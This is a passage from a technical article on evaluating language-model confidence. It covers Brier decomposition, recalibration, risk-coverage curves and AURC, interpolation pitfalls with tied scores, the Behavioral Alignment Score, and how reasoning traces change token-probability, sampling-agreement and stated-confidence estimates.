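$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)\,p_k^2 = (p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$$

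If $\bar{y}$ is the overall accuracy, averaging over the groups and rearranging the last term gives

$$\mathrm{BS} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability, $\sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2$, is the squared calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution, $\sum_k w_k (q_k - \bar{y})^2$, measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, and higher is better. Uncertainty, $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, depends only on the overall accuracy. The table adds a version of channel A whose confidence is always 0.95.

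| Channel | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 0.7) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| A, overconfident (always 0.95) | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.2725 |
| B | 0.115 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.115 |

Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, calls a forecast useful if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, because it then beats a constant forecast equal to the event's overall frequency. One badly overconfident level can be enough to make a forecast fail this test. In Siegert's artificial example, the event's true probability takes six equally common values from 0.05 to 0.55. The forecaster states each one correctly except 0.55, which it states as 1. Reliability is 0.034 and resolution is 0.029, so always forecasting the overall frequency, 0.3, would do better.

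The three parts add up exactly to the Brier score only when all the answers in each group have the same confidence. For the ten invented answers used earlier to explain ECE, the parts calculated from five bins add up to 0.213, while the Brier score is 0.210. Small samples also inflate reliability and resolution. In Siegert's simulations with 250 forecasts, each was about 0.003 too high on average.

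### What rescaling can and cannot repair

Rescaling replaces each confidence with a new one that depends only on the original. If channel A gave every answer a confidence of 0.95, mapping 0.95 to 0.7 would cut its ECE from 0.25 to 0 and its Brier score from 0.27 to 0.21. No mapping can do better, because answers with the same original confidence must all receive the same new one.

Channel B can improve much more. Mapping 0.9 to 1 and 0.6 to 0 brings both its ECE and its Brier score to zero. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) proves that, in general, resolution equals the variance of the confidences after recalibration. If that variance is zero, the channel has no information about which answers are right.

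The result also depends on the type of rescaling. Temperature scaling multiplies the log-odds of each confidence by a positive constant, so it can't move 0.6 below 0.5. Fitting a temperature to channel B by minimising log loss gives confidences of about 0.95 and 0.63. The ECE falls only to 0.22, and the Brier score rises slightly, to 0.12. Isotonic regression doesn't have this limit, so it can find the better mapping.

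Any strictly increasing mapping leaves the AUROC unchanged, and isotonic regression can change it only by merging different confidences into ties. AUROC therefore measures something different from resolution. In the earlier example of 60 answers at 95% and 40 at 85%, the 85% group was more accurate. Resolution is positive because the groups differ in accuracy, but the AUROC is 0.27, worse than chance. Only a mapping that reverses the order of the groups could use this difference in accuracy. Isotonic regression would give all 100 answers a confidence of 0.88.

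*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* shows the same limit in real models. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token-based confidence, and rescaling cannot close that gap without changing the order of the answers. Stated confidence still helped predict when a model would decline to answer, so it contained some information that token-based confidence lacked.

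### Reversals in the 2023 results

In several of Tian and colleagues' results, stated confidence is better calibrated but scores worse on other metrics. The table compares the one-guess percentage with label probability (agreement among ten samples) on TriviaQA. Higher selective accuracy is better.

| Model and channel | ECE | ECE, scaled | Brier score, scaled | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
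| Claude 1, label probability | 0.074 | 0.079 | 0.117 | 0.915 |
| Claude 1, stated | 0.049 | 0.059 | 0.160 | 0.839 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, label probability | 0.151 | 0.124 | 0.156 | 0.865 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, stated | 0.071 | 0.067 | 0.186 | 0.793 |

For both models, the stated percentage has the lower ECE before and after temperature scaling, but a worse Brier score and lower selective accuracy. Since its calibration error is smaller, the worse Brier score probably comes from lower resolution, lower accuracy, or both.

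The published figures can't separate the two, because label probability was evaluated on majority answers and the stated percentage on single guesses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude 1's majority answers were right 85% of the time and its single guesses 80%. If each measure always gave a confidence equal to its accuracy, the Brier scores would be 0.13 and 0.16. The difference in accuracy would then account for about three quarters of the gap in the table, even though neither measure could rank answers. Selective accuracy has the same problem, because ranking answers at random gives, on average, the overall accuracy.

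Across 15 combinations of model and question set, the one-guess percentage beat label probability in 12 cases on ECE, in 10 on scaled Brier score and in 8 on selective accuracy. That study therefore supports stated confidence much more strongly for calibration than for deciding which answers to keep.

The reversal can also happen in the opposite direction. On TruthfulQA, Claude 1's stated percentage had a slightly higher ECE than its label probability (0.440 against 0.432) and nearly the same selective accuracy (0.411 against 0.418). But after scaling, the stated percentage had a much lower Brier score (0.204 against 0.335), probably because label probability is 1.0 when all ten samples match, and scaling can't lower a 1.0.

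### Building a risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted answers (the selective risk) against the share of answers accepted (the coverage) as a program accepts answers one at a time, from highest to lowest confidence. The table gives both values at each step for the ten invented answers from the introduction.

| Answer added | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
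|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 ✓ | 10% | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.94 ✓ | 20% | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 ✗ | 30% | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.88 ✓ | 40% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 ✓ | 50% | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 ✓ | 60% | 1 | 0.17 |
| 0.65 ✗ | 70% | 2 | 0.29 |
| 0.55 ✗ | 80% | 3 | 0.38 |
| 0.45 ✓ | 90% | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 ✗ | 100% | 4 | 0.40 |

A stricter threshold doesn't always lower the risk. Accepting six answers gives a risk of 0.17, but accepting only the top three gives 0.33.

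The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises the whole curve. If there are no ties, it is the average of the selective risks, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines it:

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{(i)}$$

Here $R_{(i)}$ is the error rate among the $i$ most confident answers. The ten answers have an AURC of 0.234. A random order would average 0.40, the overall error rate. A perfect order, with all four errors last, gives the minimum of 0.113, which is above zero because accepting every answer includes the errors. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) subtracts this minimum to get the excess AURC, which is 0.122 here and zero for a perfect ranking. Channel B has an excess AURC of zero despite its ECE of 0.25.

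AURC gives a lot of weight to errors with high confidence, because an early error stays in every later average. The wrong answer at 0.90 contributes 0.143 of the 0.234, and the one at 0.30 contributes only 0.010. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) considers this weighting excessive. It instead divides the accepted errors by the number of all questions, including the rejected ones. The area under this generalised curve depends only on AUROC and accuracy $a$:

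$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

For the ten answers, this is 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.14. AURC suits someone who wants the accepted answers to be reliable, and AUGRC suits someone who wants to limit undetected errors across all questions.

Kim and Kang report AURC for fixed answers, so differences in accuracy can't affect their comparison the way they may have affected the one by Tian and colleagues. Stated confidence had an average AURC of 0.444, while token probability had 0.496 after the bare question and 0.392 in the "Guess:" slot. Token probability had lower ECE than stated confidence in both contexts, so it would look like the better measure in both if only ECE were reported. But stated confidence was better for selective prediction in the bare context, where its AURC was lower.

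### Tied scores and interpolation

The formula for AURC assumes that every answer has a different confidence. Stated percentages and sampling agreement produce many ties, and a threshold can only accept or reject a tied group as a whole.

In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), Qwen3-32B labelled 872 film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative and stated its confidence in each label. It used only eight different confidence values, and gave more than half of the labels 95%. Rejecting the 23.6% of labels with the lowest confidence left an accuracy of 97.9%. To reach 98%, a user had to raise the threshold to the next value the model had used and reject 39.7%.

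Ties also affect the area under the curve, because a program has to interpolate between the available thresholds. Merdjanovska and colleagues use the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), which plots accuracy against the share of answers rejected. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between neighbouring points, while step interpolation keeps accuracy at its lower value until the next threshold. Channels A and B show how much the choice of interpolation matters.

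| Channel | AUARC, step | AUARC, linear |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.955 |

Channel A gains 0.15 from linear interpolation even though it has no useful threshold. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1.0 when every answer is rejected, so interpolation draws a straight line from 0.7 to 1.0, although no threshold gives an accuracy between those values. A channel that puts most answers in its top group benefits in the same way.

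This probably explains much of the largest change that Merdjanovska and colleagues found. They tested several methods on four classification tasks, and their table gives results for two models. The agreement method used four samples, so its score could take very few values.

| Method | Qwen3-32B, linear | Qwen3-32B, step | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, linear | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
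| Sampling agreement | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.814 | 0.703 |
| Stated percentage | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| Two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.795 | 0.775 |
| Mean of four stated percentages | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Label token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 | – | – |

Under step interpolation, sampling agreement fell from first to last for both models, and the mean of four stated percentages came first. Merdjanovska and colleagues found linear interpolation in the public code of several earlier studies, often because the code used a general scikit-learn function that adds up trapezoids. Researchers comparing published AUARC values need to check which interpolation rule each study used.

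Step interpolation, which Merdjanovska and colleagues call the correct rule, is correct for a program that can only apply a threshold, but a program could also pick at random among tied answers. If staff had time to check only 10 of the 100 answers, the program could send them a random 10 of channel B's answers at 0.6. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, accordingly averages the risk over random orders within each tied group. Under this rule, channel A has an AURC of 0.30 and channel B has 0.052, equivalent to areas of 0.70 and 0.948 when accuracy is plotted instead of risk. Random ordering removes channel A's unearned gain without penalising channel B for having only two values.

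The curve also needs a rule for coverage below the smallest available value. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found an implementation in which the risk dropped to zero there, which favours methods with large groups of answers tied at the highest confidence. The paper instead extended the last measured risk to zero coverage. This extension would also remove channel A's gain under linear interpolation.

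### Weighting the digits of a stated percentage

Merdjanovska and colleagues also propose a way to break the ties. When a model writes "95%", it also gives some probability to other digits in each position. Their method, which they call verbalization logprobs, replaces the written number with an average over those digits:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,\big[\,10\,P_{\text{tens}}(d) + P_{\text{units}}(d)\,\big]$$

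Here $P_{\text{tens}}(d)$ and $P_{\text{units}}(d)$ are the probabilities that the tens digit and the units digit, respectively, are $d$. Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8, 8 with 0.15 and 7 with 0.05, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.7, 0 with 0.2 and 8 with 0.1. The tens contribute 87.5 and the units 4.3, so the confidence is 91.8% instead of the 95% the model wrote. Another answer marked "95%" would probably get a slightly different number.

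The sum treats the two digits as independent, which is an approximation. The units probabilities are computed after the model has written 9, and they might differ if it had written 8. Calculating them exactly would take another run of the model for each possible tens digit. The formula also cannot represent 100%, which has three digits, and it works only with a tokenizer that gives each digit its own token.

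The table gives Qwen3-32B's averages over the four tasks, with step interpolation for AUARC. Cost is relative to predicting the label alone.

| Method | AUROC | ECE | AUARC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 1.7× |
| Stated percentage, digits weighted | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 | 1.7× |
| Label token probability | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 1.0× |
| Mean of four stated percentages | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 6.8× |

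Weighting the digits raised AUARC by 2.3 points at no extra cost but hardly changed AUROC or ECE. It mainly provided more thresholds. On SST-2 the number of distinct values rose from 8 to 630, and reaching 98% accuracy required rejecting 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%. Much of the measured gain therefore depends on step interpolation, under which ties lower the score. Asking for two guesses gave better AUROC (0.689) and ECE (0.202) than weighting the digits, at 2.3 times the base cost. Digit weighting also needs token probabilities, which the service Merdjanovska and colleagues used for Claude did not provide.

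### A score based on decisions

AURC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, not on its level. The Brier score reflects both, but it doesn't directly describe the choice between answering and abstaining. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Behavioral Alignment Score to measure this choice. It starts from a user with a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, who values a right answer at 1, a wrong answer at $-t/(1-t)$ and abstaining at 0. With $t = 0.8$, for example, a wrong answer is worth $-4$. On average, accepting an answer is at least as good as abstaining when its probability of being right is at least $t$, so the user accepts it whenever the model's confidence $s$ is at least $t$.

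BAS averages the results over all thresholds, giving each equal weight. Only thresholds up to $s$ contribute, so the score for one answer is

$$U = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is right} \\ s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

and BAS is the mean over all answers. The maximum is 1, and a model that always abstains gets 0. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$. Its derivative is $1 - (1-p)/(1-s)$, which is zero at $s=p$, so reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. On the 100 answers, channel A has a BAS of 0.34 and channel B has 0.54. Like the Brier score, BAS prefers channel B, but it penalises confident errors far more heavily. A wrong answer at 0.6 scores −0.32, and one at 0.99 scores −3.62.

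Wu and colleagues compare two models on four answers, two right and two wrong. The first model gives the right answers a confidence of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.3. The second gives the right answers 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.99 and 0.01. Wu and colleagues report an ECE of 0.30 for both, but they compute it without bins, as the mean distance between each confidence and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. With five equal-width bins, the first model's ECE is still 0.30 but the second's is 0.20, so the second looks better calibrated. Its BAS is −0.45, against 0.32 for the first, because of its one wrong answer at 0.99.

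They also tested stated confidence in 12 models on SimpleQA, medical exam questions and AIME. The two models in the next table had almost identical results on SimpleQA by the usual metrics.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AURC | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 0.681 | 0.75 | −2.97 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.688 | 0.74 | −1.26 |

The difference in BAS arises because Llama gave more wrong answers with confidence near 1. All 12 models had a negative BAS on SimpleQA, so a user who followed their stated confidence would have done worse on average than one who never accepted an answer.

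Isotonic regression, fitted on 1,000 other questions, removed most of this loss. The last column below, which is not from Wu and colleagues, gives the BAS of a channel that always reports the model's overall accuracy, as channel A does.

| Model, SimpleQA | BAS before | BAS after | BAS of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss-120B | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
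| Grok-3 Mini | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The recalibrated scores are all within 0.01 of the constant's score. After recalibration, the confidences no longer misled users about the models' overall accuracy, but they were of little use for choosing which answers to accept. Prompting had a similar effect. Asking for three guesses raised Llama's BAS from −2.97 to −0.25, while AURC changed little across the prompts Wu and colleagues tried.

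BAS values also depend on the cap placed on confidence, which is needed because $\ln(1-s)$ goes to minus infinity as $s$ approaches 1. Wu and colleagues use a cap of 0.9999. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 100% then scores −8.2, so a model that always writes 100% needs an accuracy of about 89% to average zero. With a cap of 0.999999, the same error would score −12.8 and the model would need 93%. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses BAS to evaluate agents, warns that one wrong answer given with near-certainty can dominate the score. Since models often write 100%, BAS results are comparable only between studies with the same cap.

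Weighting every threshold equally is also a choice, and it includes users who would accept an answer with a 10% chance of being right. Wu and colleagues also give versions that put more weight on high thresholds, and prove that reporting the true probability remains optimal. On AIME, GPT-4o's score fell from −5.06 to −13.61 under the version that weights high thresholds most heavily.

In practice, BAS agreed closely with log loss, an older proper scoring rule, because most of the models' mistakes were overconfident. The two scores differ when a model is underconfident. Suppose one model assigns 0.999 confidence to both a right and a wrong answer, and another assigns 0.001 to both. The models have the same log loss and Brier score, but BAS is −2.45 for the first and about 0 for the second, because a user who relies on the second model's confidence almost never accepts an answer.

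## How reasoning before the answer changes each channel

Many newer models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and an ordinary chat model will write one if prompted to think step by step. The trace becomes part of the scoring context, so it changes what the answer's token probabilities measure.

The probability that a model gives answer $y$ to question $x$ is an average over all the traces it could write:

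$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r)$$

$P(r \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes trace $r$ given prompt $x$, and $P(y \mid x, r)$ is the probability of answer $y$ once that trace is in the context. The answer's token probabilities in a single reply give $P(y \mid x, r)$ for only that reply's trace.

Suppose a model works through the same maths problem ten times. Six traces end in 12 and four in 15, and each time the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the answer it has just reached. A program that reads the probability from one reply reports 0.99, whether the answer is 12 or 15. Averaging over the ten traces gives 12 a probability of 0.594, if the traces that end in 15 assign it none. Sampling agreement, the share of traces that end in 12, is 0.6. The two figures are close because each trace almost completely determines its own answer.

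Sampling several replies helps only if the program compares their answers. Suppose ten reasoning traces split six to four between two answers, and each answer has a probability of 0.99 given its trace. A common entropy estimate, which averages the negative log probability of each sampled answer, gives 0.01, while the entropy of the split is 0.67. Temperature scaling can't correct the probability from a single reply either. It could lower 0.99 to 0.6, but it would do the same on a problem where all ten traces reach the same answer. Turning reasoning off doesn't recover the average over traces, because the model may favor a different answer when it responds immediately.

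### Answer probability after a trace

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measured this effect in models that answer questions about images. They compared Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly, the same model with a step-by-step prompt, and a "Thinking" version trained to reason. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 when confidence ranks right and wrong answers at random and 1 when it ranks them perfectly. Each cell lists the direct, prompted and trained results, in that order. Sampling agreement is based on ten replies.

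| Question set | Answer probability | P(True) | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (visual maths) | 0.432 / 0.219 / 0.011 | 0.473 / 0.557 / 0.291 | 0.345 / 0.684 / 0.767 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert exams) | 0.450 / 0.123 / 0.357 | 0.380 / 0.409 / 0.112 | 0.107 / 0.434 / 0.455 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 0.525 / 0.241 / 0.110 | 0.465 / 0.441 / 0.190 | 0.436 / 0.478 / 0.502 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds) | 0.710 / 0.231 / 0.120 | 0.709 / 0.314 / 0.538 | 0.525 / 0.264 / 0.223 |

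With reasoning, answer probability was worse at ranking answers on all four sets. On MathVista, the Thinking version was right 80.3% of the time, against 63.6% for direct answers, but its answer probabilities ranked answers almost at random. Sampling agreement improved with reasoning on three sets. On the pet photographs, where reasoning did not improve accuracy, agreement's score fell by about half, although Welch and colleagues describe agreement as robust under reasoning. On direct answers, agreement did worse than answer probability, probably because ten samples give only a rough estimate of a distribution that answer probability measures exactly.

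Reasoning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of answer probability in 13 of 16 combinations of model and question set, and lowered the ECE of sampling agreement in all 16. The best channel can still be poorly calibrated. Even with reasoning, Gemma 3 4B's sampling agreement had an ECE of 0.542 on MMMU-Pro, where the model answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly.

Welch and colleagues argue that the trace commits the model to a conclusion before the answer begins, so the answer's tokens become easy to predict whether or not the conclusion is right. They tested this on 3,900 OK-VQA replies whose traces mentioned the final answer. Masking every mention and rescoring the same answer raised the rejection ratio from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The test is harder to interpret on MathVista,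 where masking random tokens made the ranking much worse, perhaps because a solution stops making sense when some of its tokens are missing.

Longer traces had lower confidence on average, so trace length doesn't explain the rise in confidence. Answers that the trace mentioned more often did have higher probability, and this was also true among wrong answers. Welch and colleagues also describe a more extreme version of the effect when a model reasons and answers repeatedly in one conversation.

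During reasoning, the probability of the model's preferred answer tends to jump rather than rise gradually. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces off after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability of its preferred answer. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition maths problems, these probabilities clustered near two values, the probability before any reasoning and the probability after the full trace. The largest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

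Scalena and colleagues rescaled each trace to start at a confidence of 0 and end at 1, so the two levels are not actual probabilities of 0 and 1. They kept only traces in which reasoning raised the confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5, which means their result describes reasoning that worked. The evidence that wrong answers also saturate comes from Welch and colleagues.

The jump usually came well before the end of the trace, after 13% to 23% of the tokens for Gemma 4 26B and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. The models often rechecked their work afterward, with little effect on the answer. On AIME problems, changing a fifth of the numbers after the jump left gpt-oss-20b's answer the same in 95% of runs. When the researchers changed a fifth of the numbers before the jump and removed everything after it, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. In some traces, the model held a different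 answer earlier, with an average confidence of 0.69, and then dropped it, so high confidence partway through a trace may not predict the model's final answer.

### Reading confidence from the trace itself

If the answer tokens say little after a trace, the tokens of the trace might say more. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, developed a method called DeepConf that scores the whole trace. At each position $t$ it takes the $k$ most probable tokens and computes

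$$c_t = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_t^{(j)}$$

A higher $c_t$ means more confidence because when one token has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities with very negative logarithms, which raise the score. With $k=2$, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.31, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.80. The score can exceed 1, so it can rank traces but isn't a probability of being right.

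DeepConf averages $c_t$ over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens. It scores a trace by its lowest window, by the lowest tenth of its windows, or by its final 2,048 tokens ("tail confidence"). It then drops low-scoring traces and takes a weighted vote among the rest. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, accuracy was 91.8% for single traces, 97.0% for a majority vote of 512 traces, and 99.9% for a vote among the tenth with the highest tail confidence. The exam has 30 problems, so the last gain is about one problem. The same rule beat the plain majority vote in 11 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 14 points, and lost by up to 4 points in the other three. These results measure the accuracy of the vote and don't directly measure how far to trust the winning answer.

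*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tests whether the score mostly reflects trace length. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 16 traces for each of 500 maths problems. The table gives the AUROC for ranking right traces above wrong ones within the same problem, averaged over problems that had both.

| Way of ranking traces | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
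| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's lowest window, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Preferring shorter traces worked at least as well as using the confidence score, and the score performed at about chance once Mallappa removed the effect of length. This is partly because DeepConf scores a trace by its lowest-confidence window, and token confidence drifts slowly, so a longer trace has more chances to drift low. When Mallappa extended long MATH-500 traces from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the confidence of their lowest window fell by 0.74. With the tokens shuffled to remove the drift, it fell by only 0.15.

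The audit can't show whether DeepConf works for large models on hard problems, where Fu and colleagues found their gains. Only 31 of the MATH-500 problems and 96 of the GSM8K problems had both right and wrong traces. The 95% interval for the length-adjusted MATH-500 figure runs from 0.372 to 0.607, so a weak signal is still possible. A better vote could also have gained at most 0.5 percentage points on MATH-500, since the majority was right on 92.0% of problems and at least one trace was right on 92.5%. But after the audit, any method of this kind needs to be compared with a trace-length baseline.

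*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) does not include that baseline. Liu, Liu and Ran trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, on traces labelled right or wrong. Its only input was the sequence of token confidences, defined as in DeepConf. Most of their tests used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as the audit. NeuralConf separated right from wrong traces better than tail confidence did, and the most informative part of a trace was near its end.

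The practical gain was small. With 128 traces per question, weighting votes by NeuralConf raised accuracy from 93.33% to 94.07% on GSM8K, from 94.67% to 94.93% on MATH and from 81.67% to 82.40% on MMLU. Each test set had 300 questions, so the gains amount to about two questions on GSM8K, one on MATH and two on MMLU. One possible reason is that the AUC appears to pool traces from different questions, so a score that is higher on easy questions would do well. That wouldn't help in a vote, which compares only traces for the same question.

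### Single-pass and multi-pass estimates on maths

In their maths experiments, Ma and colleagues also averaged token probabilities over the entire reply, including the reasoning. This gave a lower ECE than averaging only the answer tokens for every combination of model and question set, although some confidence intervals overlapped. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, an ICML 2026 paper that is probably an earlier version of the same study, also finds more reliable signals in the whole trace.

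If 190 of a trace's 200 tokens have probability 0.99 and the other ten have 0.4, the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities is 0.96. If 20 tokens have 0.4 instead of ten, the mean is 0.93. This difference is small, but it could help to rank answers.

The lower ECE doesn't establish that. Answer tokens after a trace have probabilities close to 1, so almost any score with a lower average will be better calibrated on problems the model often gets wrong. A whole-reply average could also partly reflect length. In Mallappa's audit, once the effect of length was removed, mean confidence over the trace distinguished right answers from wrong ones only about as well as chance. Orgad and colleagues' maths result, which used the lowest token logit, favoured the answer tokens alone. So whether the whole trace gives the better ranking seems to depend on how the score combines the tokens.

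The whole-reply and answer-only averages are single-pass estimates because they reuse probabilities from the original reply. Ma and colleagues also tested multi-pass estimates, which run the model again. They computed one of these, P(True), both with a new prompt and by adding the True/False question to the end of the original reply. The second method was about as well calibrated as the first and processed 88% fewer extra tokens, which matters most when traces are long.

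The other multi-pass method, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the prediction changes. Ma and colleagues kept the original trace fixed and recomputed the probabilities of the answer tokens $T$ times. For answer token $j$, the disagreement between the runs is

$$\mathrm{BALD}_j = H(\bar{P}_j) - \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(P_{t,j})$$

where $P_{t,j}$ is the distribution in run $t$, $\bar{P}_j$ is the average distribution and $H$ is entropy. If every run gives the same distribution, the disagreement is 0. If one run gives "12" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.6, with the rest on "15" in both, the disagreement is 0.14. A fixed formula turns this into a confidence between 0 and 1. The measure detected uncertainty even when the answer itself stayed the same in every run.

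Neither multi-pass method samples a new trace on its repeated runs. In the earlier example, a program that drew one of the four traces ending in 15 would test how stable that answer is given that trace, without sampling any of the six traces ending in 12. Only sampling agreement estimates the average over traces, and reasoning greatly increases the number of tokens it needs. On MathVista, the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B wrote about 1,400 tokens per trace, so ten replies took about 14,000 tokens, compared with about 15 for ten direct answers.

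*Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation* tries to avoid sampling several replies to each new question by doing the sampling in advance. It measures agreement among replies to unlabelled questions and trains a small predictor to estimate that agreement from one reply. Like agreement, the predictor would probably miss errors that the model repeats in every trace.

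### Stated confidence in reasoning models

A reasoning trace can improve stated confidence in a way it can't improve answer probability. If a model weighs 12 against 15 before settling on 12, it could write "60%", even though the probability of "12" is 0.99 by the time it writes the answer.

There is some evidence that reasoning before the answer makes a model's stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, gave a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 270 questions from five sets, ranging from trivia to AIME problems. They controlled the length of its reasoning by cutting the trace off at a set budget or adding "Wait," to make the model continue. The model then wrote its answer and its confidence as a percentage. Giving it 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning raised its accuracy from 41% to 63% and the AUROC of its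 stated confidence from 0.56 to 0.80.

The next table compares stated confidence with semantic entropy, which Podolak and Verma computed from ten answers generated without reasoning. Ten short answers used about as many tokens as one 200-token trace. Each cell gives accuracy, then AUROC.

| Questions | Stated, no reasoning | Stated, 200 tokens | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact retrieval | 0.51 / 0.66 | 0.53 / 0.84 | 0.47 / 0.89 |
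| Maths | 0.27 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.73 | 0.25 / 0.86 |
| All 270 | 0.39 / 0.56 | 0.55 / 0.72 | 0.37 / 0.88 |

The fact-retrieval result is the most persuasive because reasoning hardly changed how many answers were right, so the higher AUROC must come mostly from better confidence. The comparison with semantic entropy is less clear, especially on maths, because the two methods scored different answers. Without reasoning, the model got three quarters of the maths problems wrong, and many of those errors may have been easy to detect because the ten answers differed.

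These gains are in AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Podolak and Verma describe them as better calibration, which AUROC doesn't measure. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, stated confidence averaged about 95% on right answers and about 80% on wrong ones. At 63% accuracy, that gives an average confidence of about 89%, so the model was still far too confident, with an ECE of at least 0.26.

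Other evidence is mixed, partly because studies measure different things. Welch and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yoon and colleagues as finding that slow, deliberate reasoning can improve the calibration of self-reported confidence. Podolak and Verma cite a 2025 paper by Zeng and colleagues as evidence that reasoning can improve stated or token-level calibration. But reasoning isn't enough on its own, since the percentages that GPT-4 and Qwen3-8B stated after reasoning through maths problems still clustered at high values.

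Welch and colleagues measured "self-reported confidence", a form of P(True), as the probability of "yes" when the model judges its own answer. A step-by-step prompt improved the ECE of this measure on MathVista and MMMU-Pro for all four models but worsened it on OK-VQA for all four. Changes in accuracy may explain some of this, because reasoning lowered accuracy on OK-VQA and raised it in most of the MathVista and MMMU-Pro tests. In the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B, P(True) ranked answers worse than it did for direct answers on all four datasets. The reasoning prompt also included an instruction to explain the model's confidence before answering "yes" or "no". That explanation is itself a trace, so the probability of "yes" may saturate in the same way as the probability of an answer.

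### A reader that sees only the trace

Podolak and Verma argue that DeepSeek has no hidden estimate of its own confidence and that its percentage only summarises the alternatives in the trace. To test this, they gave a separate model, GPT-4o mini, the part of the trace that came before DeepSeek's final answer and percentage. GPT-4o mini listed every answer considered in the trace, then chose the one DeepSeek was most likely to give. Podolak and Verma measured uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities GPT-4o mini assigned to the listed answers. If it gave Cambridge 90% and London 10%, for example, the entropy was low.

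With traces of about 3,400 tokens, the reader's entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, nearly the same as DeepSeek's own 0.851. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.57. This correlation was low when the reader had no reasoning to read, and it rose as the traces got longer.

This is good evidence that a long trace contains enough information to rank answers about as well as the model's own percentage does, but weaker evidence about where that percentage comes from. With a correlation of 0.57, the reader and DeepSeek disagree on many questions, so their equal AUROCs don't show that they used the same information. The instructions also told DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, and the trace in a published example includes the words "My confidence is high". The reader may have used such remarks as well as the alternatives. It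 could also have used its own knowledge, since a trace usually restates the question.

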